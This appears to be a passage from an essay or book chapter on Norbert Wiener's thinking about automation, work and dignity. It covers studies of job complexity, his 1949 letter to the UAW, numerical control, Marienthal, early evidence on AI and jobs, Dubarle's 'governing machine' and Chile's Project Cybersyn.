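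She also accuses Wiener of inventing a villain. She says he blames oppression, manipulation and death on a rigid machine that reduces people to ants, while treating his own flexible machines as innocent. This criticism is more damaging. A warehouse that times every worker, compares the results and raises the targets each week has plenty of feedback and adapts very well, but it can still treat people as cogs. A machine's flexibility doesn't protect workers unless they can use it too. Hayles goes too far, though, when she says that Wiener's only remedy for the automatic factory was the platitude that men must not let machines take over. Bynum reports that Wiener met union leaders, managers and policy makers to discuss new rules.

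### What dull work does to the mind

Wiener offered no evidence that repetitive work harms the people who do it. Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, sociologists at the American National Institute of Mental Health, made the best-known attempt to find some. In 1964 they organized interviews with 3,101 employed men across the United States. Ten years later, interviewers returned to a random subsample and questioned 687 of the men again. *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility* (1978) compares the two sets of interviews.

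They asked each man in detail what he did with documents, tools and other people, and how much thought and independent judgment it took. They used his answers to estimate how complex his job was. To measure intellectual flexibility, they combined perceptual tests with ordinary problems. They asked him how he would choose between two sites for a hamburger stand, and had him give arguments for and against cigarette advertising on television. A man who could see both sides of the issue scored higher.

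Clever men may simply get more interesting jobs, so a correlation between the two measures would prove little. Kohn and Schooler therefore estimated both directions of influence together. If F is a man's flexibility and C the complexity of his job, their model looked roughly like this:

F₁₉₇₄ = a·F₁₉₆₄ + b·C₁₉₇₄ + background
C₁₉₇₄ = c·C₁₉₆₄ + d·F₁₉₆₄ + background

The model estimated the effect of a man's job on his mental flexibility and the effect of his flexibility on his later job, and it included background such as education and family origins. Both effects were positive. The effect of a man's present job on his flexibility was about a quarter as large as the effect of his own flexibility ten years earlier. Men who were more flexible in 1964 also tended to have more complex jobs by 1974, and this effect was stronger than the effect of the job on flexibility.

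A quarter is less than it may sound, because there was little change to explain. After correction for measurement error, flexibility in 1964 and in 1974 had a correlation of about 0.93, so most men kept nearly the same rank. The study also has serious limits. It covered only men, and nobody assigned them to their jobs at random. With only two rounds of interviews, separating b from d depends on assumptions about which background factors affect a man's job but not his thinking, and the reverse. Different assumptions could give different numbers.

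Later studies mostly found the same. Schooler, Mulatu and Oates (1999), in *The Continuing Effects of Substantively Complex Work on the Intellectual Functioning of Older Workers*, followed up members of the sample in the mid-1990s, this time including women. Complex work still seemed to improve intellectual functioning, and it did so more in older workers than it had twenty years before. Surveys in Poland and Japan found similar associations, but they questioned people only once, so they are much weaker evidence about causes. Smart, Gow and Deary (2014), in *Occupational Complexity and Lifetime Cognitive Abilities*, tested 1,066 Scots at about seventy who had all taken an intelligence test at eleven, a childhood measure that Kohn and Schooler lacked. People whose jobs had involved complex work with data or with other people did better in old age, even after adjusting for their childhood scores,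 but the complexity of their work accounted for only one or two per cent of the variation between people.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Wiener's fear. Simple work probably dulls people a little over many years, but it certainly does not turn them into ants. Even a small effect matters in the case of the contented worker, because the job may slowly change the mind he judges it with. But Wiener's charge of degradation does not depend on this harm, since a galley slave whose mind was undamaged would still have reason to complain.

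In 2001, Schooler and Mulatu found that intellectually complex leisure seemed to improve older people's mental functioning much as complex jobs did. If this is right, people need something mentally difficult to do, but it may not have to be paid work.

### Purpose without work

Hannah Arendt, a German-American political philosopher, doubted that people would know what to do with this freedom. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she divided human activity into labour, work and action. Labour, such as cooking or cleaning, meets the needs of the body, and its results last only briefly. Work makes lasting things, such as tables and cathedrals. Through action, which includes speech, people begin something new among equals and show who they are. Arendt feared that automation would free people from labour in a society that had forgotten the higher activities that made this freedom worth having.

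Arendt's scheme exposes a weakness in Wiener's. He measured a job by how much of a person's capacity it used, but a brilliant advertising man may use all his intelligence without ever acting in Arendt's sense. She was also harsher about behavioural science than Wiener's critics were. She thought the trouble with its theories was that they might become true, because people in a society of jobholders might come to behave automatically. Yet her ranking of activities is hard to accept as it stands. Nursing a dying parent is labour by her definition, since the washing and feeding leave nothing durable behind, but many people would call it among the most meaningful things they ever did.

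John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, is much more optimistic about the end of employment. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that the structure of paid work makes it bad for most people. Employers have too much power over their workers, contracts are insecure, and jobs spread into free time. No single worker can easily escape these conditions. He therefore welcomes the automation of work, but he worries more about automation in the rest of life, because when a machine makes a discovery or solves a problem, it cuts the link between human effort and valuable results, and people may become passive.

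Danaher's preferred answer is a life built partly around games. He borrows from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, use clubs when they could carry the ball to the hole. Games can demand skill, patience and friendship, and on the evidence about leisure they might well keep a mind flexible. A chess master may be as absorbed in what she does as a surgeon, but games seldom give players the surgeon's knowledge that somebody needed the result.

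In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the problem beyond paid work. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid jobs, from deep redundancy, in which human effort becomes unnecessary for almost anything. Someone who loses his job can still keep fit, study or bring up his children. But even these pursuits would lose much of their practical point if a pill gave the benefits of exercise, a device implanted knowledge, and a robot were a better parent.

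Bostrom thinks a good life would still be possible. People could have intense pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and adopt artificial purposes, much as a climber decides to reach a summit without bottled oxygen. They would also have some purposes they could not delegate. If I have promised to visit a friend, a robot cannot keep the promise for me, and a family cannot hire a machine to honour its dead. These examples are more convincing than the pleasures because they explain why it matters who does the thing. They also restore the sense of being needed that is hard to get from Danaher's games.

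The Vatican rejects the premise that people should hope to escape from work. In January 2025 its departments for doctrine and culture issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. The note treats work as part of the meaning of human life and a path to personal growth, and it opposes making the replacement of human workers a goal of technical progress. It also warns that artificial intelligence can take away workers' skills, put them under automated surveillance and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. This is close to Wiener's complaint. But the note grounds human dignity in the belief that God created people in his image, so a person's worth does not depend on ability or success. For those who share this belief, it avoids the problem of ranking more securely than anything Wiener wrote. In May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals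 that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) defended workers during the first great industrial revolution. He said artificial intelligence now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

If machines became able to do nearly everything better, however, a policy of preserving jobs to protect dignity could defeat itself. Suppose a company kept a clerk to copy figures that a computer had already checked, only because it thought work was good for her. Once she found out, she could fairly complain that the company credited her with less than her full status, which is Wiener's own definition of degradation. The Vatican's view is stronger where people want help from another human being, as many patients do from a nurse. Those patients would still have a reason to want the nurse even if a machine were better at her job, so her work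 does more than keep her occupied.

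## The automatic factory and Wiener's letter to the car workers' union, 1949

Wiener wanted machines to take over repetitive jobs he considered degrading, but he feared what would happen to the people who held them. He called the coming change a second industrial revolution. In the first, engines had replaced human and animal muscle, until a man with a pick and shovel could make a living only from work the bulldozer left behind. He expected the new machines to replace what he called judgments of a low level, in offices as well as factories.

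### How the factory would work

Wiener described a future car factory in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. A high-speed computer would control the order of operations. Programming it, which Wiener called taping, would require a highly skilled person, but most of that work would need doing only once. The computer would take readings from instruments that served as sense organs, such as photoelectric cells, thermometers and thickness gauges, and act through motors, valves and clutches, which he called effectors. To rivet a car frame, for example, a photoelectric device would use spots of paint to bring the tool close to the right place. The tool would then find its exact position by pressing against smooth metal lugs on the frame, firmly but not hard enough to damage them. The instruments would also measure the result of each operation so the computer could correct the next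 one. Wiener compared the whole factory to a complete animal, and a computer without instruments or effectors to an isolated brain.

Wiener expected the computer to inspect the products too, using sequential analysis, a method developed by the statistician Abraham Wald and others. An inspector tests items one at a time and keeps a score of how much better the results fit a bad batch than a good one. Suppose 1 per cent of the items in a good batch are defective and 5 per cent in a bad one. The score starts at 1. Each defective item multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each sound item multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. An inspector who accepts a one-in-twenty risk of error in either direction rejects the batch when the score reaches 19 and passes it when the score falls to 1/19. The inspector would therefore reject the batch if the first two items were defective and pass it if the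 first 72 were sound. Wiener pointed out that a clerk could already apply such rules without understanding the logic behind them, so a computer could too.

Much of the equipment already existed. Canneries, steel-rolling mills and oil refineries used automatic controls, and Wiener thought a standardized computer for factory control might cost only a few thousand dollars. He expected corner groceries and garages to escape automation, because they were too small to pay for the machines or their work was too varied. He estimated that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to come into wide use, though he admitted he was no expert on the economics. He thought a war with a country like Russia could cut this to less than five years, because the army would take the workers and the government would pay for machines to replace them.

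### Competing with slave labour

Wiener called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its economic conditions. An employer who can buy a machine has no reason to pay a worker more than it would cost to have the machine do the same work. If a machine inspects cans for a tenth of a cent each and a woman can inspect 600 an hour, her work is worth at most 60 cents an hour to the cannery. The American minimum wage rose to 75 cents in January 1950, so the cannery would dismiss her. Without a minimum wage, she could keep her job by accepting 60 cents, and then less as the machines improved.

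Wiener predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". His argument does not prove this, because it only limits the pay for one task. The inspector may find a job that no machine can do. Cheaper inspection may also lower the price of canned fruit, and people would create work by buying more of it or by spending the money they save on something else. Mass unemployment follows only if machines take over tasks faster than people can move to others, or if machines eventually take over nearly all tasks. Wiener's economic argument therefore depended heavily on his forecast of how quickly the automatic factory would arrive.

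Wiener did not trust the market to introduce automation at a safe speed. He wrote that industrialists would install the new tools wherever they expected immediate profit, just as lumber and mining companies had taken what they could and left the public to "pick up the pieces". An owner could make his money and get out before the crash reached him. Even well-meaning employers can cause this harm, because a manufacturer who automates keeps all the wages he saves, while the lost spending of his former workers hurts every business they bought from. Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), liked to tell how a Ford manager showed him some new automatic machines and asked how he would collect union dues from them. Reuther said he had asked in return how Ford would sell them cars.

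In *Cybernetics*, Wiener had written that the answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling, and that reaching it would take much planning and struggle. He said almost nothing about what institutions such a society would have.

### The letter to Reuther

In the spring of 1949, two men from General Electric asked Wiener for help with industrial controls. Noble's history of automation, *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984), identifies them as Philip Alger and Edward Lynch. Alger wanted advice on servomechanisms, the feedback devices that position a machine's moving parts, and Lynch wanted Wiener to lecture to the company's engineers. Wiener refused both requests. He then approached a researcher he knew in the unions and an official of the typographers' union, but they were too busy with immediate struggles to take up a more distant problem.

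On 13 August he wrote to Reuther, whose union was one of the largest in the country. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) gave the union the technical advice he had refused to give the company. He wrote that the best course was to build a small, cheap, fast computer, connect it to instruments and moving shafts, and monitor the shafts so that the computer could correct them. This would lead to "the factory without employees". He expected a critical situation in ten to twenty years, or large-scale unemployment within two years if war forced the country to replace its workers quickly.

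Wiener offered to support Reuther, without payment, in either of two policies. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to make the machines and securing the profits for an organization devoted to labour, or it could try to suppress the ideas completely. If the union did nothing, Wiener would probably look for a company with a liberal and honest labour policy, although he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

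In 1947, Wiener admitted that the aircraft company could get his missile paper elsewhere. By 1949 he had concluded that refusing was not enough, because if he merely stood aside, people less friendly to labour would develop the machines. That conclusion was an advance on the 1947 letter, but it also undermines his offer to suppress the ideas, which he said were "very much in the air".

The plan for union ownership was more promising, though incomplete. A union that sold control equipment would make money whenever a factory dismissed its members, and it would have to decide what it owed people who no longer paid dues. Union officials would also direct the machines in place of managers, and workers outside the union would have no more say than before. Portside's *Why trade unions should fund automation* (2018) uses the phrase "stealing a march" but argues that unions should influence which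 kinds of automation engineers develop. It contrasts this with a robot tax, which it interprets as Wiener's suggestion, though his letter mentions no tax.

Reuther telegraphed within days that he was deeply interested and wanted to meet once the union had finished negotiating with Ford. The negotiations were a real reason to wait, since in September the union's newspaper, *United Automobile Worker* (1949), reported that the union had told Ford to negotiate or receive notice that the contract would end. The two men stayed in touch, and the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists a folder of their correspondence that runs to 1952. But they never built the organization Wiener had proposed, and *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that his approaches to labour produced no coordinated planning.

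The union did act on automation, but in a different way. In November 1954 it presented a report on automation to its bargaining conference, which the magazine Computers and Automation (1955) printed the following April. In June 1955 Ford agreed to pay into a fund that topped up the benefits of workers the company laid off. The fund made layoffs less painful but gave workers no say in which machines Ford bought. It is unclear whether Wiener's letter contributed to any of this.

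### An unpublished essay and a kinder view of managers

Wiener also tried to reach the public through the *New York Times*, which asked him in 1949 to describe the coming machine age. Its Sunday editor, Lester Markel, sent back his first draft for rewriting. The paper later asked for the first draft again, hoping to combine it with the second, but Wiener was in Mexico and gave up on the article. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012, and the journalist John Markoff published long extracts the following year.

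The essay "The Machine Age" contains Wiener's harshest forecast, "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", which he expected if factories acquired the new machines and went on valuing people solely for what their routine work was worth. He compared the machines to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death in a factory. He warned that machines would do what people asked for, not what they ought to have asked for. He was still gloomy in August 1950, and the Brooklyn Daily Eagle (1950) quoted his fear of a "decade or more of ruin and despair".

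By 1954 Wiener had become more hopeful. He wrote that since the first edition of his book he had attended two large meetings with business managers, and was delighted that many of them recognized the social dangers and their own obligations. Managers had certainly begun to listen to him. TIME's *Come the Revolution* describes him as guest of honour at a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management in Manhattan. Yet remarks at such meetings are weak evidence of what managers will do when a competitor installs cheaper machines. Wiener's 1950 argument had been about what is profitable, and he repeated it in 1954, a page before praising the managers' good will.

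### Who chose the machine tools

In 1949, the year of Wiener's letter, the U.S. Air Force began funding the development of numerical control, and engineers did much of the work at MIT, where Wiener taught. Industry later preferred numerical control, which was programmed in an office, to record-playback, which copied a skilled machinist's movements. Noble uses this history to argue that people with power choose among technical possibilities, and that what looks like progress along a single path is partly the result of politics.

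The Air Force said it needed light, complicated aircraft parts that ordinary methods could hardly produce. Noble argues that this need came from an earlier design choice. American planners wanted heavily equipped aircraft with fairly small engines, so they had to save weight in the frame. Soviet designers built simpler aircraft with larger engines. In 1949 the Soviet MiG-15 had a thrust-to-weight ratio of 0.5, against 0.3 for the American F-80, and did not need such difficult machining.

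Some of the inventors openly wanted to make skill unnecessary. Frederick Cunningham, a physicist at the Arma Corporation in Brooklyn, designed a lathe that read its movements from a roll of paper and cut a piece in four minutes that took a skilled machinist thirty. He noted that the operator "does not even need to know what the machine is going to do". This is close to what Wiener meant by degradation, since the job demands almost nothing of the operator and Cunningham saw no reason to explain it to them.

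Noble's critics offer an economic explanation. The cost of writing a numerical control program was spread over every part in a batch, and the factory could use the program again for the next order. A programmer could also correct one instruction and leave the rest alone. With record-playback, a machinist had to cut a good first part, and a change in the design might mean cutting and recording another. A machinist also couldn't record a part that was too complicated to cut by hand. Programming became cheaper as computers did. On this view, managers would have chosen numerical control even if they had no wish to weaken the machinists.

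Arma's experience gives the critics some support. The company demonstrated its lathe in 1950 and received hundreds of inquiries but no orders, which is surprising if managers would pay almost anything to be rid of skilled men. But the economic explanation does not fit the early years of numerical control very well. The Air Force paid for the research and later bought machines for its contractors, so private firms were not simply choosing the cheapest method at their own expense. The critics are more convincing about why numerical control spread than about why engineers developed it so much further than record-playback.

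The effect on skill was also milder than Noble's account suggests. In *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills* (1991), Jeffrey Keefe found that the technology had barely changed the average skill level in American machine shops. Many operators learned to edit programs, and someone still had to notice when a tool was about to break.

So military officers, engineers and managers made the decisions without consulting the machinists. The UAW had largely accepted this arrangement for its own members. In its five-year contract with General Motors in 1950, the union secured pensions and regular raises, and agreed that a rising standard of living depended on better machines and a "cooperative attitude". Wiener had wanted the union to help direct the new technology, but it bargained for a share of the proceeds.

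### What unemployment did to Marienthal

Wiener thought workers had more than money at stake, but he offered no evidence about how people live when their work disappears. The classic study is *Marienthal: The Sociography of an Unemployed Community*, which Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published in German in 1933. Marienthal was an Austrian village near Vienna that depended on a textile factory until the factory closed in 1929 and 1930. The research team visited over the winter of 1931–32, when about three-quarters of the village's 478 families were living on unemployment relief.

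The researchers opened a file on every family. They collected life histories and meal records, and asked people to write down what they did in each hour of a day. They also gathered data that didn't rely on self-reports, such as library loans and how often people stopped while walking down the main street. To gain the villagers' trust, they organized medical consultations and a sewing course, and distributed clothes.

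Before the closure, many people in Marienthal had been active in politics and clubs, but once they had unlimited time they did less. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. Nearly two-thirds of the men observed on the main street stopped at least twice, while most of the women, who still had houses to run, kept moving. Many men could hardly say how they had spent the day. Many of the women, despite being busy, said they wanted to return to the factory, and not only for the wages.

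The researchers classified 69 per cent of the families as resigned, meaning that they kept their homes in order but had stopped making plans. They called 23 per cent unbroken and 8 per cent broken. A family's mood corresponded closely to its income. Among the families they studied in more detail, the unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, the resigned 30, and the most apathetic 19.

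This makes it hard to separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income. The study also had no comparison village, and it took place in a depression, when people had little hope of finding another job and could lose their relief if they did odd jobs. It cannot show what would happen in a rich society where machines did the work and everyone had a comfortable income. Jahoda later argued that employment gives people more than pay, including daily structure, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. But clubs, churches and universities can also provide these, and many aristocrats lived well without jobs for centuries.

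A recent experiment in the same place addresses the question a little more directly. In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a guaranteed job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for a long time. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, partly by choosing at random who started first. Those with jobs had higher incomes and reported more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Their physical health did not improve measurably. Austria is now a rich country with a welfare state, so Jahoda's list seems to apply outside a depression. But the jobs also raised people's incomes, and the unemployed still lived among neighbours who worked, which may feel quite different from being idle when everyone else is idle too.

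### The forecast and the outcome

The mass unemployment that Wiener predicted did not arrive. The American unemployment rate averaged less than 7 per cent in every year between 1950 and 1970, compared with about 25 per cent in 1933. The Detroit Free Press reported in the 1960s that car industry employment was again close to its 1955 record. Henry Ford II told the paper that none of his company's stamping plants was as automated as when it was built. War did not reliably speed up automation either. After fighting began in Korea, Arma abandoned its automatic lathe partly because it had so many military orders for gunfire control equipment.

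Commenting on a paper Wiener published in 1952, Samuel (1981) explained why the automatic factory came so slowly. Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist who had disputed Wiener's views on the purposes of machines in 1960, wrote that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had not appreciated how hard it is to connect a computer to the physical world. Even menial factory jobs depend on vision, which engineers were only then learning to imitate. The linguist Mark Liberman agrees in Language Log's *AI panics* that Wiener badly underestimated the difficulty of pattern recognition and of controlling complicated robots. A reader of the post defends the forecast by noting that General Motors installed its first assembly-line robot in 1961. That was within Wiener's ten to twenty years, but a single robot falls far short of the factory without employees that he predicted.

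Wiener had written in "The Machine Age" that a machine can do anything we can do "in a clear and intelligible way". This was a good guide to what computers would do first. A bookkeeper's rules are already written down, but a fitter who feels that a bolt has gone in crooked can rarely explain how he knows. Wiener had also called the problem of giving machines sense organs "already effectively solved". Machines could already measure temperature, but giving them sight was still an unsolved problem.

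Samuel thought that the use of computers had grown fastest in handling information, which Wiener had expected them to do badly. This is fair to Wiener's 1952 paper, in which he denied that machines would soon do the work of file clerks and librarians without human help, but less fair to his book, where he wrote two years later that machines could do most of a factory's clerical work. Samuel added that computers would have displaced many more office workers than factory hands if the growing economy had not demanded so much more data processing. People bought more data processing as it became cheaper, a possibility the slave-labour argument leaves out.

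Steel executive Benjamin Fairless had made a similar point in the 1950s. According to TIME's *The Full Measure*, he called the fear of automation "just plain silly" and noted that the number of telephone operators rose by 79 per cent between 1940 and 1950, despite the spread of dial telephones. But national totals can hide what happens to particular people, and Wiener, though wrong about the economy as a whole, had good reason to worry about those already in the jobs. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American cities whose exchanges switched to dialling in the decades before 1940. Young women who entered the labour market after the switch found other jobs at about the same rate as before, but women who were already operators were more likely to be out of work or in lower-paid jobs ten years later. Car workers had a comparable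 experience from the 1960s, when, according to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, over a million factory workers lost their jobs to automation, 160,000 of them in Reuther's union.

The evidence about artificial intelligence has so far followed a similar pattern, though this time newcomers seem to be losing most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Their employment had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The Yale Budget Lab found no comparable disruption across the whole labour market in 2025, and rising interest rates may explain part of the decline among young programmers.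 Lawmakers have mostly regulated how employers use software to manage people. Two such laws, in Illinois and the European Union, give workers no say in whether their employer replaces them. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal. The European Union directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a digital platform.

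## Machines that govern: Dubarle's warning of 1948 and Chile's Project Cybersyn

Wiener expected employers to install the new machines for profit. Dominique Dubarle, one of the first reviewers of *Cybernetics*, asked what a government might do with them. Dubarle was a French Dominican friar and philosopher who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic. His review appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948 under the headline "Towards the governing machine...". Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls it the newspaper's first account of cybernetics.

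Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the French text. Dubarle listed machines that engineers had built or could foresee for compiling bibliographies, running a postal-cheque office, aiming guns, playing chess and helping blind people read print by ear. Each gathers information and turns it into knowledge or a decision. Dubarle wondered whether a machine could do the same for a whole society.

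### The best-informed player

Markets and public opinion show some regularity when millions of people are involved, even though nobody can say what one shopper will do tomorrow. A machine could therefore collect figures on production and trade, and work out the most probable course of events from people's average psychology. In Wiener's translation, it would also use "the quantities which it is possible to measure", but Dubarle's French phrase can equally mean the measures a government could take. On that reading, the machine would forecast the effect of each policy, which would be far more useful to a ruler.

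Dubarle thought the anti-aircraft predictor proved that machines could work with probabilities, and that the prospect of a chess-playing machine proved they could choose a good move. He then turned to John von Neumann's theory of games, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do. A governing machine would make the state the best-informed player in every such game, and the only one coordinating all the rest. Everyone else would have to choose between ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would not need violence.

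Suppose a government buys grain at 10 francs a sack in the autumn. A farmer can store his grain until spring for 1 franc a sack, so he gains by waiting if the spring price is above 11. But a government that can predict how much grain farmers will hold back can release enough from its own stocks to bring the spring price down to 9. The farmer is left with 8 francs after storage, so in future he sells in the autumn, even though nobody has threatened him.

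### Keeping people predictable

Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon, because the rules of human games are incomplete and shift as players react to each result. His example was the Gallup Poll, which had just forecast that Thomas Dewey would beat President Truman. This is weak evidence for his point, because the pollsters had stopped interviewing well before election day. They missed late changes of mind, which may not have been reactions to the forecast.

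Dubarle thought only two conditions could make prediction stable. Either most people would be so unaware of the game that skilled players could exploit them, perhaps while deliberately dulling their awareness, or people would have enough good will to leave their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges. Wiener translated Dubarle's *inconscience* as "ignorance", but "unawareness" is closer, since people can know a great deal about their government without noticing how it steers them. In both cases, people do not change their tactics when someone predicts them, because they are unaware of the game or have handed over their decisions.

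Dubarle therefore thought his century could bring either endless turbulence or a political Leviathan that would make Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state seem a pleasant joke. He feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" depended on deliberate injustice.

His claim that stability requires people to be unaware or to surrender their decisions is too strong. Drivers in France predictably keep to the right because other drivers do. They all know the rule, and none of them has handed over a decision to a privileged player.

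Even a forecast that people react to can come true. In 1954 the American social scientist Herbert Simon proved this for elections. Suppose 52 per cent of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters become overconfident and stay home when a forecast shows her ahead. If the published forecast is p per cent, let her actual vote be 52 − 0.5(p − 50) per cent. If a pollster publishes 52, the candidate will get 51, but if the pollster publishes 51⅓, the candidate will get exactly 51⅓. Simon showed that such a forecast must exist as long as the vote changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

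But to find it, the pollster must know how voters will react, and Dubarle objected that their reactions keep changing. They are most likely to change when the forecaster and the public want different things. Drivers gain nothing by surprising each other, while the farmer would gain a great deal by surprising the government. Dubarle's warning therefore applies best to a state that wants something its citizens would resist if they understood it.

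### Wiener's answer

Wiener called Dubarle's review "very penetrating" and quoted much of it in 1954. As with other machines, he feared the people who might use the governing machine, not the machine itself. He added that leaders might govern without it, through political techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if they had been conceived mechanically. A colonial governor who judges a province only by its tax receipts already rules this way without a machine.

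Wiener, who had distrusted the military authorities since the war, thought a governing machine of this sort was already at work on both sides of the Cold War. He meant small groups of officials who used game theory to make policy in a machine-like way. He suspected the Russians had improved on the American version by allowing for the opponent's fatigue. But he described his evidence only as "rather in deed than in words" and gave no examples, so this was little more than a guess.

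Wiener worried that such officials had know-how without know-what, the judgment of what our purposes should be. He thought the player-piano owner's delight in the mechanism was admirable in a second-year high-school student, but not in someone on whom the country's cultural future depended. A minister could similarly take pride in a forecasting machine's accuracy without asking what the forecasts were for.

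Somebody has to tell a governing machine what counts as a good result. Suppose one policy would produce 4 per cent unemployment and 8 per cent inflation, and another would produce 7 per cent unemployment and 3 per cent inflation. If the machine adds the two figures and picks the lower total, it will choose the second policy, which scores 10 against 12. If unemployment counts double, it will choose the first, which scores 16 against 17. A better forecast would make these figures more accurate, but it would not settle how much a lost job matters compared with rising prices.

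Dubarle suggested that the cybernetics teams recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. Wiener agreed, and added that those who use such knowledge must know why they wish to control people at all. This is good advice for the teams, but it gives the public no role. Even if a philosopher on the staff persuaded the minister to count unemployment double, the unemployed would have had no say in the decision.

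Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, returned to Dubarle's subject in a 1980 *Le Monde* article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. By then the average French person appeared in about two hundred computer files. Kalfon wrote that governing machines made the people who held them more effective without making them wiser. He also noticed that slow paperwork had let citizens escape official control, though he wondered whether this was a real freedom or only a convenience. Pièces et main d'œuvre, an activist group hostile to most new technology, present the digital health passes of 2021 as a direct continuation of what Dubarle and Kalfon described. But a health pass comes closer to Kalfon's fear than to Dubarle's, because it enforces a known rule at a door rather than predicting what people will do or outplaying them.

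### Stafford Beer in Chile

Chile's government under the socialist president Salvador Allende tried to run part of the economy by cybernetics. *Allende la informatica y la revolucion* (Riviere, 2010) begins its account with Dubarle's review. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a young engineer in the government, wrote to ask for help from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. The government was nationalizing companies faster than it could learn to manage them. Beer came to Santiago that November, and the result was Project Cybersyn, short for "cybernetic synergy". The historian Eden Medina has done the fullest research on the project, in the article *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) and the book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011).

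Beer believed that any organization able to survive, from a cell to a country, needs five functions, which he numbered as systems. System One consists of the parts that do the work, such as the factories in an industry. System Two stops them from interfering with each other. System Three manages them day to day and allocates resources, while System Four watches the outside world and plans ahead. System Five sets policy and balances present needs against future ones. Each working part contains the same five functions on a smaller scale, so a factory has its own System Five, and so does the industry it belongs to.

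Beer wanted the lower levels to solve their own problems wherever they could. He later described explaining the model to Allende on a piece of paper. When he reached System Five, he was about to say that this represented the president, but Allende remarked, "At last, the people." Beer's story shows what both men hoped for, but it does not explain how the people were to do the job of System Five.

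One of the project's four parts was a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over wires between the nationalized factories and a computer centre in Santiago. The telex machines made the project possible, because Chile had few computers and the project relied on a single mainframe. Adamson, in his essay on Wiener's socialism, calls this "early internet-style connectivity". That overstates what a telex network could do, but it did let distant factories exchange information within hours.

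Statistical software called Cyberstride was to check the figures the factories sent. Beer reduced each activity to a few ratios. If a cement works produced 60 tonnes a day, could produce 80 with its present equipment, and could produce 100 after removing its bottlenecks, its productivity was 60/80, or 0.75. Beer called the ratio of 80 to 100, or 0.8, its latency. Its overall performance was the product of the two, 0.6. Low productivity suggested the plant was using its equipment badly, while low latency suggested it needed investment.

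The program then used a Bayesian method to assess whether a low figure mattered. The method keeps a probability for each explanation and revises it as data arrive. Suppose that after one bad day the odds are five to one that the cause is temporary, such as a power cut, rather than a lasting decline. The next day is bad too, and a second bad day is twenty times more likely if the decline is lasting. The odds are now four to one in favour of a lasting decline. The software would warn the factory first. The warning would go to the level above only if the factory failed to fix the problem within an agreed time, and so on upwards. Beer relied mainly on this delay to protect the factories' independence.

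The team also worked on a computer model of the whole economy, which stayed experimental. They built an operations room with seven swivel chairs in a circle, facing screens on the walls, and people changed the displays with large buttons in the armrests. The room looked like the set of a science-fiction film, but designers drew many of the displays by hand and projected them as slides. Beer left out keyboards because he expected that the men in the chairs would not know how to type. He hoped workers would one day use the room too.

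### The strike of October 1972

Cybersyn's most important test came before its software or its operations room was ready. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against Allende's government, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Food, fuel and raw materials stopped moving. Flores proposed using the telex network to run an emergency command centre, and the network carried about two thousand messages a day. Factories reported what they lacked, and officials used the reports to find materials and direct the few trucks still running.

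The network helped the government keep essential supplies moving, but it did not end the strike. Allende ended it in November by bringing military officers into his cabinet. Many workers had kept their factories open themselves, and neighbouring factories had formed their own councils to share supplies. These councils gave workers more control than Cybersyn ever did, without needing its software.

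The strike also changed how officials saw the project, because they had found the telex machines useful and were much less interested in Beer's plans for reorganizing management. By 1973 Beer was complaining that the government had taken up his tools separately and dropped the organizational change meant to go with them. According to Medina, about a quarter of the nationalized firms, which earned roughly half the sector's revenue, had joined the system to some degree by May of that year. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the project before the team finished it.

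### Did Cybersyn spread direction or centralize it?

Beer wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories, since they knew best how the work was done, but this seldom happened. Medina found that the engineers who made the models dealt mostly with managers and technical staff, and that few workers took part in the project or knew much about it. A model could therefore describe the workers' labour accurately without including anything they wanted to change.

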